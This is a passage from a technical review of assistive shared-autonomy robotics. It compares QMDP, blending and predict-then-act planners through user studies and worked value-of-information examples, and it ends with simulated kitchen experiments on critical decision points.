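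| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row matters for anything that has to respond quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues could switch off the search after training with no loss of performance, because the network had already learned to make the moves the search would have produced. The heavy computation was done in advance, which the exact methods could manage only for tiny problems.

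AssistanceZero also helped real people. Participants built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and with the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After it placed several wrong blocks and the participant broke one or two, it removed the rest.

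Those corrections resemble the resistance that people gave Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive robot. AssistanceZero's search can in principle favor a move for the correction it would provoke, because a simulated human action changes the predicted house. But the main comparisons are with PPO and imitation, not with a planner that has the same predictions and ignores what its own moves would reveal. It is therefore still unknown how much of the improvement comes from planning to learn.

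## User studies of the whole belief against the most likely goal

Switching from predict-then-act to QMDP lets a robot make better use of what it already knows about a person, without trying to find out more. In three user studies published together in 2017, Javdani and colleagues tested whether this switch helps people. Every participant in each study tried every method, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one method.

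### Grasping: faster but not preferred

Ten people, nine men and one woman, steered a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. All had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. One joystick moved the hand horizontally and another moved it vertically. Each person grasped each object once with QMDP assistance and once with blending. The blending system used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based measure of confidence, so it gave no help until the hand was fairly close to an object.

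People were faster with QMDP than with blending (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). The differences were largest in the trials that had taken longest with blending. Part of that pattern is probably chance, since an unusually slow blending trial widens the gap regardless of how long the QMDP trial takes.

Yet people leaned towards blending. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use it at 4.9 on average, compared with 4.1 for QMDP. When asked to compare the two directly, from 1 for blending to 7 for QMDP, they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, though a study of ten people could easily miss a real preference. Participants felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One found QMDP a little faster after some practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The leaning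 towards blending surprised Javdani and colleagues, because people in earlier studies had tended to like whatever made them faster.

The joystick recordings help explain the disagreement. People who preferred blending had often pushed against the QMDP assistance. The researchers calculated the assistance that one of them would have received if the software had known the goal, and the person's pushes sometimes opposed that too. A better estimate of the goal would not have removed this conflict, because the person was trying to reach the object in a different way from the software. This person was still faster with QMDP.

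### Feeding: a harder task and a different preference

Eating is one of the most important uses for an assistive arm, but people who own one generally don't try it because it takes too much effort. For the second study, Javdani and colleagues had 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 use a Kinova Mico, a commercially available assistive arm. Participants steered a fork until it was above one of three bites of food, then held down a button, and the arm speared the bite by itself. They said beforehand which bite they wanted, so the researchers could check whether they got it.

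Besides QMDP and blending, participants tried full autonomy, in which the software chose the bite, and steering without assistance. They made five attempts with each method. The researchers left out one person who had not understood the instructions, and another missed the blending trials because one of the robot's fingers broke.

| Measure | QMDP compared with blending | QMDP compared with no assistance | Blending compared with no assistance |
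|---|---|---|---|
| Success | higher (p = 0.0498) | higher (p = 0.021) | not significant |
| Time | shorter (p < 0.001) | shorter (p < 0.001) | not significant |
| Switches of control mode | fewer (p < 0.001) | fewer (p < 0.001) | not significant |
| Joystick input | less (p < 0.001) | less (p < 0.001) | less (p < 0.05) |
| Feeling of control | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p = 0.008) | lower (p = 0.002) |
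| Wish to use the system | higher (p = 0.012) | not significant | not significant |
| Preference ranking | higher (p = 0.006) | not significant | not significant |

QMDP did better than blending on every objective measure, although the difference in success only just reached significance. Participants again felt less in control with QMDP, but this time they preferred it to blending. They did not clearly prefer QMDP to no assistance, even though it made them faster and more successful. On average they ranked unassisted steering above both blending and full autonomy, but not significantly.

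Full autonomy was the fastest method, but its average success rate was slightly below QMDP's. The camera sometimes located a bite inaccurately, and a person who could still steer could sometimes correct the error. QMDP made this difficult because it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place. Its belief covered which bite the person wanted but not where that bite was, so the person's corrections could not change its estimate of the position.

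### Why early help mattered

The most tedious part of the task came first: turning the fork to point down at the plate, which meant switching between control modes. The blending system could not identify the bite confidently until the person had finished turning the fork. It assisted for only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, while the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds with QMDP. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me". With QMDP, eight of the 22 people never switched modes.

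Grasping required little rotation, and the hand could turn at the end, when the blending system had already identified the object. People therefore lost less by waiting for help. Javdani and colleagues think this may be why preferences differed between the studies, and the participants' comments support this explanation. But the first study also used different controls and recruited only people with robotics experience, who may have minded the steering less.

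The feeding study is strong evidence against making people wait for help, but much weaker evidence for averaging over goals. The fork had to point down for every bite on the plate, so a most-likely-state planner that picked a bite at random and started immediately would also have turned the fork down. The blending system started late because of its distance rule, which planning for a single goal does not require.

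### Gift-wrapping: fewer collisions but slower work

In the third study, the person and the robot worked on separate tasks at the same table. Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues first reported it in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* in 2016. Each of 28 participants tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped the same boxes. It was difficult to tie a bow on a box while HERB was stamping it, so the robot watched the person's hand to infer which box to avoid.

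The predict-then-act robot waited until its confidence that one box was the person's goal reached 50%, then chose a different box and ignored the person until it had stamped that box. The QMDP robot kept updating its belief and could change direction as it moved. For comparison, a third robot stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The researchers excluded two people who had not followed the instructions.

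| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the robot to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time for both to finish | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Participants who experienced a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Average rating without a collision (out of 7) | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Average rating with a collision | 4.4 | 4.9 | – |

The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. There were no collisions with QMDP, but they took up 0.44% of the time with predict-then-act (p = 0.027). People were idle for an average of 0.46 seconds with QMDP and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order (p = 0.048). Both papers' abstracts say that QMDP also reduced idle time compared with predict-then-act, but neither paper found a significant difference between the two. Collisions lowered people's ratings (p = 0.018), while the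 choice of method had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.73).

The two papers disagree about total time. Pellegrinelli and colleagues found no significant difference between QMDP and predict-then-act. In 2017, Javdani and colleagues reported the same averages but found that QMDP was significantly slower (p = 0.032). The later paper's less strict correction for multiple comparisons does not explain the disagreement, because the stricter correction would raise the p-value only to about 0.048, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

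It is also hard to tell how much of either result comes from the belief. The QMDP robot chose its movement one small step at a time, while the other two optimised a whole movement, which made them faster. The predict-then-act robot hit people partly because it stopped watching them. If it had kept checking which box was most likely and changed course when necessary, it might have avoided most of the collisions while still planning for one goal.

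### A comparison of two passive planners

None of these studies included a robot that gathered information on purpose. In the gift-wrapping study, Pellegrinelli and colleagues assumed that the person's movements do not depend on the robot's, so in their model no movement by the robot could reveal anything about the person. Real people, however, react to a robot beside them. If HERB had reached slowly towards a box, the person might have given it up or hurried to take it, and either reaction would have been informative. The robot could have made this movement, but its planner would have assigned no value to the reaction.

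The results therefore can't show whether QMDP loses anything by not probing. They also don't cover the strongest single-goal method, which starts immediately and replans at every step. Work on robots that avoid pedestrians provides a closer test of averaging. According to Javdani and colleagues, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues showed in 2012 that planning over all of a pedestrian's possible goals worked better than using only the most likely one. But the 2012 work used an approximate POMDP solver, which can also account for future information, so the improvement may not come from averaging alone.

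### Newer ways to use the whole belief

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system that blends the person's command with one from an expert program. A neural network sets the program's share, γ, using the whole belief and the surroundings, including nearby obstacles. The researchers trained the goal inference and the choice of γ together to make the belief more useful for deciding how much to help.

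Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target, completing 4,320 trials in all. They succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, taking 3.30 seconds on average, and in 72.1% without assistance, taking 8.44 seconds. With the best competing method, which stepped in only when it estimated that its own action was better than the person's, they succeeded in 92.5% of trials and took 5.07 seconds. When participants set the amount of help themselves, they succeeded in 86.8% and took 4.5 seconds.

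BRACE, a newer system, also performed better than the competing methods, but the study doesn't show how much using the whole belief contributed. Participants did not try a version of BRACE that used only the most likely goal, and the competing methods differed from BRACE in several other ways.

BRACE also uses its belief differently from QMDP: it decides how strongly to assist, while QMDP chooses a direction that suits several goals. BRACE's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start, when the goal was least certain, and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. In the feeding study, the QMDP robot gave the most help relative to the person's input near the start. Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best γ falls as uncertainty rises, but their proof requires that help become more valuable as the belief becomes more certain. Turning the fork did not meet this condition, because it was equally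 useful whichever bite the person wanted.

A small example shows when averaging is better than planning for one goal. Suppose the best share of control is 0.8 if the person wants target A, which is in a narrow gap, and 0.2 if they want target B, which is in the open. The loss is the squared distance from the best share, and there is a 60% chance that the person wants A.

Plan for A: γ = 0.8, expected loss = 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144

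Average over both: γ = 0.56, expected loss = 0.6 × 0.24² + 0.4 × 0.36² ≈ 0.086

Averaging reduces the loss by about 0.058 here, and it would not reduce it at all if both targets required the same share. Farhadi and colleagues offer a formula for this advantage, but it compares averaging with already knowing the goal. In this example the formula gives 0.086, which is the loss that remains after averaging.

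*Assistron* (2026) applies a related idea to a vision-language-action policy, which can produce several different movements for the same instruction. Simple blending may combine the person's command with a movement that conflicts with it, so the system instead uses the command to guide its choice from the policy's whole distribution of movements. In a test where people put a grape into a drawer, this helped more consistently than simple blending. But the instruction had already specified the task, so the uncertainty was about how to do it, not what the person wanted.

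Giving help throughout a task does not guarantee success. In the study by Du and colleagues, a system that always gave the robot half the control succeeded in 10% of trials, far fewer than when people steered alone.

### Control and knowing what the robot has inferred

The loss of control that people reported in 2017 also appears in later work. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick and set the amount of assistance with a dial. More goal-directed autonomy reduced their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing what happened. People were more satisfied with BRACE, although a few still preferred to steer alone. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to features such as a display that highlighted the goal BRACE had inferred and showed how much it was helping.

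A robot can also use its movements to show which goal it has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot that keeps a belief about the person's goal but helps only with the most likely one. The robot chooses movements that make progress towards that goal and would look unlikely if the person wanted anything else. In a simulation with two targets close together, 20 participants identified the inferred target in only 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than guessing, and in at least 96% with the clearer movements.

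On a real arm with 15 participants, the clearer movements reduced joystick effort by 27% (p = 0.004) but made the task 12% longer. People could see that the robot had inferred their goal correctly, so they steered less. The study had no QMDP condition, but a QMDP arm's movements would probably be harder to interpret while it is uncertain, because moving between two objects doesn't show which one has the higher estimated probability. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, and they warn that clear, forceful movements could make such errors harder to ignore.

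### Evidence from disabled users

These systems are mainly for people with motor impairments, but the feeding study recruited only able-bodied people, and Farhadi and colleagues screened their participants for neurological diseases that could affect movement. Researchers have studied other questions with disabled people. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot and preferred to have more control. Their completion times did not differ detectably between methods.

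Two projects from 2025 also involved disabled people, but neither tested whether belief-based help works better for them than help with the most likely goal. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* surveyed people with severe motor disabilities, their families and medical professionals about what they wanted from an arm, but the people who then tried the arm had no motor impairments. *Giving Sense to Inputs* includes an exploratory study in which wheelchair users engaged strongly with a shared-autonomy system, but it calls for more rigorous evaluation.

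The results from able-bodied people may not apply to disabled users. Someone who finds every push on a joystick tiring may value early help more than participants in the feeding task did, and mind the loss of control less. But that person would also push less often or less accurately, so the robot would have less evidence about the goal.

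## When ignoring future information costs nothing and when it costs a lot

A small example can show what a robot loses by never probing, because the best possible plan is short enough to work out by hand.

An assistive arm estimates a 60% chance that the person wants cup A and a 40% chance that they want cup B. Fetching a cup ends the task, with no penalty for the right cup and a penalty of 10 for the wrong one. The arm can also probe by moving towards one cup and watching how the person reacts. Each probe carries a penalty of 1, and the reaction points to the right cup 90% of the time, independently each time. The arm can also wait, which carries a penalty of 0.5.

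### If the person waits for the robot

Suppose first that the person does nothing until the arm moves, so waiting reveals nothing. A most-likely-state planner fetches A immediately, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4.0.

If the arm probes instead, the reaction points to A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and to B with probability 0.42. The belief then becomes

P(A | reaction points to A) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931

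P(B | reaction points to B) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.857

The arm fetches whichever cup the reaction points to and is wrong 10% of the time, so the total expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0. No plan has a lower expected cost. Even when the probability of having the right cup is 85.7%, and fetching it has an expected cost of 1.43, a second probe would raise the expected remaining cost to 1.57.

QMDP scores each action as if the goal were about to be revealed. Waiting scores 0.5, probing 1 and fetching A 4, and QMDP picks the lowest score, so it waits forever. A predict-then-act planner with a 90% confidence threshold also waits forever, because its confidence stays at 60%.

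Without the option of waiting, QMDP probes, because probing is now the cheapest way to put off the decision. If the reaction points to A, it fetches A, since the expected cost of 0.69 is less than the cost of another probe. If the reaction points to B, fetching has an expected cost of 1.43, so QMDP probes again. A second reaction pointing to B raises the probability of B to 98.2%, and QMDP fetches it. A reaction pointing to A cancels the first one and returns the belief to where it started. If x is the total expected cost, then

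x = 1 + 0.58 × 0.69 + 0.42 × (1 + 0.786 × 0.18 + 0.214·x)

which gives x ≈ 2.07. QMDP's loss is therefore either 0.07 or unlimited, depending on whether the designer let the robot do nothing.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) also observe that QMDP often does nothing when the goal is ambiguous. Doing nothing doesn't set the person back, so it is harmless if the person carries on with the task. For assistants that can ask questions, the paper suggests adding a little look-ahead, in which the planner simulates a few actions and reactions before applying QMDP's score.

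Here the planner has to simulate three steps to find the optimal plan, where a lower score is better. With one step, waiting scores 1.0 and probing scores 1.5, so the arm waits. With two, waiting scores 1.5 and probing 1.82, so it still waits. With three, waiting scores 2.0 and probing 1.97, so the arm probes, as the optimal plan requires.

### If the person acts anyway

Now suppose the person keeps steering, so that each wait brings the same 90% signal as a probe. Waiting is half the price, and probing has no advantage. The optimal plan is to wait for a signal and fetch A if it points to A. If it points to B, the arm waits again, because 85.7% is not yet enough:

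x = 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.69 + 0.42 × (0.5 + 0.786 × 0.18 + 0.214·x)

This gives x ≈ 1.29, compared with an expected loss of 1.34 for QMDP. At 93.1% confidence, QMDP compares a loss of 0.69 for fetching with 0.5 for waiting, so it waits for a signal it doesn't need. It fetches only when its confidence is above 95%.

| Planner | Person waits for the robot | Person acts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 2.0 | 1.29 |
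| QMDP | no limit (2.07 if it cannot wait) | 1.34 |
| Predict-then-act, 90% threshold | no limit | 1.29 |
| Most likely goal, fetched immediately | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The threshold planner matches the optimum partly by luck. With a threshold of 95%, it would behave like QMDP and incur a penalty of 1.34, and with one of 85%, it would fetch after the first signal and incur a penalty of 1.5.

Both losses in the right-hand column come from committing at the wrong time, not from failing to probe. QMDP commits slightly too late because it assumes the next signal will resolve the uncertainty. Immediate fetching loses far more because it ignores evidence that would have arrived after a short wait.

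### What one more signal is worth

Let p be the probability of the likelier cup. Fetching now has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Fetching after one more signal has an expected cost of 1.0, as long as p is below 90%. The value of that signal, before subtracting what the robot pays for it, is therefore

value of one signal = 10(1 − p) − 1

The value of the signal is 3.0 when the likelier cup has a probability of 60%, and 0.43 when it has a probability of 85.7%. Above 90% the value is zero, because the same cup would remain the likelier one even after a contrary signal.

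A large change in the belief can therefore be worth nothing. At 93.1%, the next signal would move the probability of A either up to 99.2% or back to 60%, and an arm about to fetch would choose A in both cases. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use this to save computing time. Their planner considers possible observations only at beliefs where doing so improves the result by more than a chosen fraction κ. Over d steps, with rewards of at most R per step, they prove that the total loss is no more than

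κ · R/(1 − γ) · (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

The guarantee is conservative. With R = 1, γ = 0.95, ten steps and κ = 1%, it limits the loss only to 1.6, when the highest possible total is 8.0.

Valuing signals one at a time can also make a robot stop too early. When the person keeps steering and the arm gives B a probability of 85.7%, the next signal is worth 0.43, less than the 0.5 it costs to wait for it. An arm that considered only that signal would fetch B, at an expected cost of 1.43. Waiting has a lower expected cost, 0.92, because the arm can wait again if the next signal contradicts the last.

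Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, consider actions that only provide information and would be pointless if the state were known. They argue that when the information is worth more than the action costs, planners built from known-state solutions lose at least the difference. In the cup example, the most-likely-state planner loses exactly the difference, 2.0, because the signal is worth 3.0 and the probe costs 1.

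They also apply the argument to QMDP, where it fails. They assume that QMDP never takes an action that would be pointless if the state were known, but an action that is best for no single goal can still have the highest average value across goals. In their version of the tiger problem, listening has a reward of -1 and reveals the tiger's position, while opening the right door has a reward of 100 and opening the wrong door has a reward of 0. They conclude that QMDP would open a door at random. But their own formula gives listening a value of 99 and opening either door a value of 50, so QMDP would listen.

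In the one-shot tiger problem that Chen and colleagues use, which ends when the agent opens a door, QMDP even matches the optimal plan if later points count in full. Both listen until the sounds from one side lead by three. How well QMDP does depends on whether the informative action is also the way to delay that loses the fewest points. Listening is the only way to delay in the tiger problem, but the arm that can wait loses fewer points by waiting than by gathering information.

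Planners that account for future information can still undervalue it. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that POMCP often spends too few simulations on information-gathering actions because their reward comes later. With limited planning time, it may therefore underestimate how useful those actions are.

### Conditions for losing little or nothing

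A planner can safely ignore future information when the robot's action affects neither the next observation nor the next visible situation. The exact POMDP equation adds the expected cost of acting now to the expected cost of everything that follows, and in this case the second part is the same for every action. The robot can therefore choose the action with the lowest immediate expected cost. QMDP makes the same choice because its own estimate of the future cost is also the same for every action.

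QMDP can lose something by ignoring future information even when the robot's actions don't affect its observations. If the person keeps steering, the robot gets equally good signals whether it waits or probes. Probing is then useless, but because fetching ends the task, the robot still has to decide when to stop collecting signals.

Ignoring future information is also safe when the same plan is best for every goal. The lowest average cost then equals the average of the lowest costs, so QMDP's estimate is exact and knowing the goal would not change the plan. Turning the fork down towards the plate nearly met this condition in the first part of the feeding task. If only the best next action is the same for every goal, ignoring future information is not guaranteed to be safe, as the tilted gripper example showed.

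Cheap mistakes also favour acting early. Suppose the person waits for the robot and a wrong fetch costs r instead of 10:

Fetch A now = 0.4·r

Probe, then fetch = 1 + 0.1·r

Fetching immediately is better when r is below about 3.3. If the person can hand back the wrong cup and the arm can then fetch the other, r might well be that low. The mistake would also reveal the person's goal, as it often did with Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive robot.

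The last condition is that learning costs too much or reveals too little. With r at 10, a signal is worth 3.0 at the initial belief, so the arm should not probe if probing costs more. If a probe costs 1 and the person's reaction indicates the right cup with probability q, probing and then fetching has an expected cost of 1 + 10(1 − q). This is lower than the expected cost of fetching immediately only when q is above 70%.

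QMDP can gather too much information as well as too little. Its score for a probe ignores q, so an arm that cannot wait would choose any probe that costs less than 4, however uninformative. If a 90% signal costs 3.5, the arm's average total cost would be 4.5, compared with 4.0 for fetching immediately.

The same probe is worth more to a robot that has no other source of evidence. Being able to probe lowers the best achievable cost from 4.0 to 2.0 if the person waits for the robot, but does not lower it at all if the person keeps steering. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) proves more generally that added information is worth most when the observations that arrive by default are always uninformative.

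### Estimating the loss without solving the problem

An engineer usually cannot compute the optimal cost for a real robot, but can bound it. QMDP's estimate is a lower bound, and the simulated cost of any policy the robot could follow is an upper bound. *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (2021) uses a similar pair of bounds and concludes that a policy is good if its simulated cost is close to the lower bound.

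Suppose again that the person keeps steering. A robot that knew the goal from the start would have a cost of 0, which is a valid lower bound on the optimal cost but not a helpful one. QMDP's score for its best action gives a lower bound of 0.5, because it assumes the goal stays unknown for one step. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* confirms that this bound is always at least as close to the optimum as the simpler one. QMDP's cost in simulation is 1.34, so it is at most 0.84 above the optimum.

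A one-step look-ahead before applying QMDP's score raises the lower limit to 1.0, and a two-step look-ahead raises it to 1.19, so QMDP's loss is at most 0.15. The loss must also be at least 0.05, because the 90%-threshold planner incurs a penalty of 1.29 in simulation.

A wide gap between QMDP's lower limit and its simulated result is less conclusive than a narrow one. For the arm that must probe because it cannot wait, the lower limit is 1.0 and simulation gives 2.07, although QMDP is almost optimal. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) warns that limits based on perfect information can be quite loose. The standard remedy is to penalize the imaginary, better-informed robot for using its knowledge. Suppose fetching A at the start carries a penalty of 4 if A is right and a credit of 6 if A is wrong. For a robot that doesn't know the goal, these cancel on average, because 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6.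 A robot that knows the person wants A incurs the full penalty if it fetches A at the start. The right penalties close the gap completely, according to *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020).

If the person never moves and the arm can wait, the simulation of QMDP never finishes. This test would therefore expose the stall before anyone built the robot, but only if the simulated person also waited. Both limits come from the robot's own model. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) proves a limit on QMDP's loss, then gives an example where the agent's initial belief is wrong and the loss is as large as the problem allows.

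### A guarantee for greedy assistants

Simulations have to be redone for every new task. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) instead sought results for whole classes of assistants in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. They consider a person and an assistant who take turns, where the assistant sees everything except the person's fixed goal.

Their first result is that deciding whether any assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. Predictable effects make this decision only NP-complete for ordinary POMDPs, but they don't help in a hidden-goal problem because the person's behaviour can supply the randomness.

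In the proof, each goal the person might have is one clause of a long logical formula. The person and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, and the assistant earns a point if the person's clause is true at the end. The person chooses at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal from their moves until it is too late to use the information. Fern and Tadepalli call such problems pathological because people usually act in ways that serve their goals.

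They therefore add three assumptions: the person can do the task competently alone, always accepts help that suits the goal, and can ignore unsuitable help without penalty. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers to help with one action, such as opening a door or showing a shortcut to a computer folder. If that action suits the goal, the person takes it and the assistant earns a point. Optimal planning is still PSPACE-complete when the world itself is random, but a simple greedy rule comes with a guarantee.

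The greedy assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done. It offers the action that suits the listed goals with the highest total initial probability, without accounting for what the person's response might reveal.

Each rejected offer nevertheless removes at least half the remaining probability. If the offered action suited at least half of it, the rejection rules out all those goals. If it suited less than half, so did every other action, including the one the person took instead, and only goals that fit that action remain. After n rejections, the surviving goals have a combined initial probability of at most 2^−n. The true goal g is always among them, so

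P(g) ≤ 2^−n, and therefore n ≤ log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side, averaged over the possible goals, is the entropy of the initial belief. An assistant that knew the goal would have no offers rejected, so the entropy also limits how much better any planner could do than the greedy assistant. With 16 equally likely goals, the greedy assistant has at most four offers rejected, however long the task lasts. On some tasks with 16 goals, any assistant would have an average of two rejected. If the greedy assistant doesn't know the initial probabilities and treats all N goals as equally likely, it still has at most log₂ N offers rejected.

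The greedy rule is optimal when each goal allows only one suitable action in each situation, because the assistant's offer then changes neither what the person does next nor the situation that results. If several actions are suitable, the person takes whichever one the assistant offers, so the offer affects both.

These guarantees don't apply to the two-cup example, because the person cannot ignore a wrong fetch that carries a penalty of 10 and ends the task. The proof also requires a rejection to rule out goals with certainty, which a reaction that is wrong 10% of the time cannot do. Chen and colleagues say the approach is unlikely to perform well when a task requires exploration.

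Fern and colleagues recognised that practical assistants often break the three assumptions, and they used QMDP and related scores for those that do. They expected such methods to work because a person's first few actions often reveal the goal even if the assistant does nothing. In a simulated task where the assistant opened doors for someone crossing a grid, looking three steps ahead raised the share of actions it saved from 54% to 62%, but also raised the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Stalling was never a risk in that task, because opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing.

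## Measured gains from gathering information

The two-cup example shows that probing can help, but trials are needed to find out whether it still helps in a task with many goals and a long series of steps. The trials have to measure how well the task goes as well as how accurate the robot's estimate is. In September 2026, Ghose and colleagues counted both correct guesses and wasted steps in a simulated kitchen, where a robot helps a person cook without knowing which meal the person has in mind.

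### Leaving the revealing step to the person

The robot tries to bring about *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For example, if the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the counter, the robot can tell which dish the person is making from where they put the kale, which goes into the bowl for the salad and into the pan for the stew.

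To recognise such situations, the planner uses a *policy bank*, a collection of plausible ways to pursue each goal. It averages the ways of pursuing goal i to get p_i, the probability of each next action by someone who wants i. A situation s, reached through a history H of earlier actions, then has the score

M(s, H) = Σ D(p_i, p_j), summed over all pairs of goals

where D is any symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The situation is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

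Suppose the salad and the stew share three unfinished steps, each also needs one step the other doesn't, and the person picks any useful step at random. The person then has a 25% chance of doing a step that shows which recipe they are making. If D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, it is also 0.25.

| Shared steps left | D, and the chance that the next human action reveals the recipe |
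|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The robot does the steps that both recipes share, until the person has only a step left that reveals which recipe they are making. The robot wastes no effort, because both recipes need the shared steps. If it instead did the step that only the salad needs, D would stay at 0.25, and the step would be useless to someone making stew.

Before each move, the planner looks four actions ahead, alternating between the robot and the person and following the five likeliest actions each time. This gives up to 625 possible futures, which it scores with

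cost = 1 · generality + 10 · change in belief

Generality measures how often the policies in the bank would produce the same sequence of actions. Fetching a spoon is more general than pouring a particular ingredient into the blender. The other term compares the belief based on the person's past actions with the belief based on the imagined future ones. The planner picks the lowest cost, but Ghose and colleagues want generality to be high, so the signs in the formula don't match the explanation.

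The researchers chose the weights of 1 and 10 by experiment. This method is explicit dual control in Hu and Fisac's terms, and it needs tuning, as the entropy bonus does.

### Extra steps in the kitchen

The kitchen has 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The person and the robot take turns, starting with the person, and neither may skip a turn. The simulated person always follows the recipe correctly. A pair that made no mistakes would need 18.7 steps on average.

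Ghose and colleagues compared their planner with three others, running three trials across the recipes:

- *Bayesian Delegation* updates a belief from the observed actions. In the version they adapted for this task, it looks two actions ahead and earns a reward for each action that fits the most likely recipe, which makes it close to a most-likely-state planner.
- Information-gain maximization is an adaptation of the method of Sadigh and colleagues. It looks four actions ahead and combines the expected gain in information with a reward for actions that fit the most likely recipe.
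- A version without history also looks for critical decision points, but ignores everything that happened before the present situation.

| Planner | Extra steps per meal | Useful steps by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 0.70 | 9.0 |
| Information-gain maximization | 7.02 | 5.8 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 9.46 | 4.6 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 3.9 |

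Because the person and the robot take turns, the last column can be calculated from the number of extra steps, assuming that only the robot wastes steps. With e extra steps, the robot takes half of the 18.7 + e turns and wastes e of them, so (18.7 − e)/2 are useful. A robot that never did anything useful would add about 18.7 steps. All four planners added fewer, so they all helped, but only the full method did close to half the cooking.

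With the full method, the robot both estimated the recipe better and performed better. It usually guessed the right recipe for the first time within the first third of the meal and made its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than with any other planner.

The planner that sought only information gain did better than Bayesian Delegation, but it wasted ten times as many steps as the full method. Ghose and colleagues attribute the wasted steps to the planner taking very specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie.

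The simulation suited the method well. The researchers trained the recipe predictor on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 for each recipe, and the simulated people followed the same kind of recipe plans, whereas real cooks make mistakes and change their minds. Adapting Bayesian Delegation may also have put it at a disadvantage, because the original method assumes that both partners act at the same time, and the adapted version planned only half as far ahead as the full method.

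The researchers also cooked two meals with a real robot arm, and a member of their team acted as its partner. The partner described each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight.

| Extra steps | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | 1 | 3 |
| Information-gain maximization | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points, without history | 7 | 8 |
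| Bayesian Delegation | 10 | 10 |

The ranking resembles the one in simulation, but two meals with a partner who knew the purpose of the experiment add little evidence about how people would respond. They mainly show that the method can run on a real robot.

### How much of the gain came from seeking information

The full method and the information-gain planner both reward actions that are likely to change the robot's belief. They differ more in how they treat the task, because the information-gain planner favours steps that fit the single most likely recipe, while the full method favours steps that fit many. Much of the drop from 7.02 extra steps to 0.70 may therefore come from choosing steps that suit several recipes rather than from gathering information better.

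Ghose and colleagues tested the two terms of the cost function separately. With only the generality term, the robot predicted the recipe well but wasted many turns because it kept avoiding recipe-specific steps. With only the belief term, it wasted fewer turns but predicted poorly. The full method did better than either on every measure. The generality-only robot predicted well even though it was not trying to learn, because doing the common steps left the person to do the ones that revealed the recipe.

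A QMDP robot would get some of the same benefit. In the salad and stew example, it would also do the shared steps first, because they help with either recipe, and the person would then face the same revealing choice. Unlike the robot with generality alone, it would switch to recipe-specific steps once its belief favoured one recipe strongly enough. The full method could still do better when several shared steps are equally useful but some leave the person with a more revealing choice, because QMDP gives those steps no extra value. The study did not include QMDP, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

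Without a record of what had already happened, the robot combined steps that no recipe combines, such as fetching a glass and a mixing spoon, and wasted 8.8 more steps per meal. The record's benefit comes from using past evidence properly, which a passive planner can also do.

### Hide-and-seek

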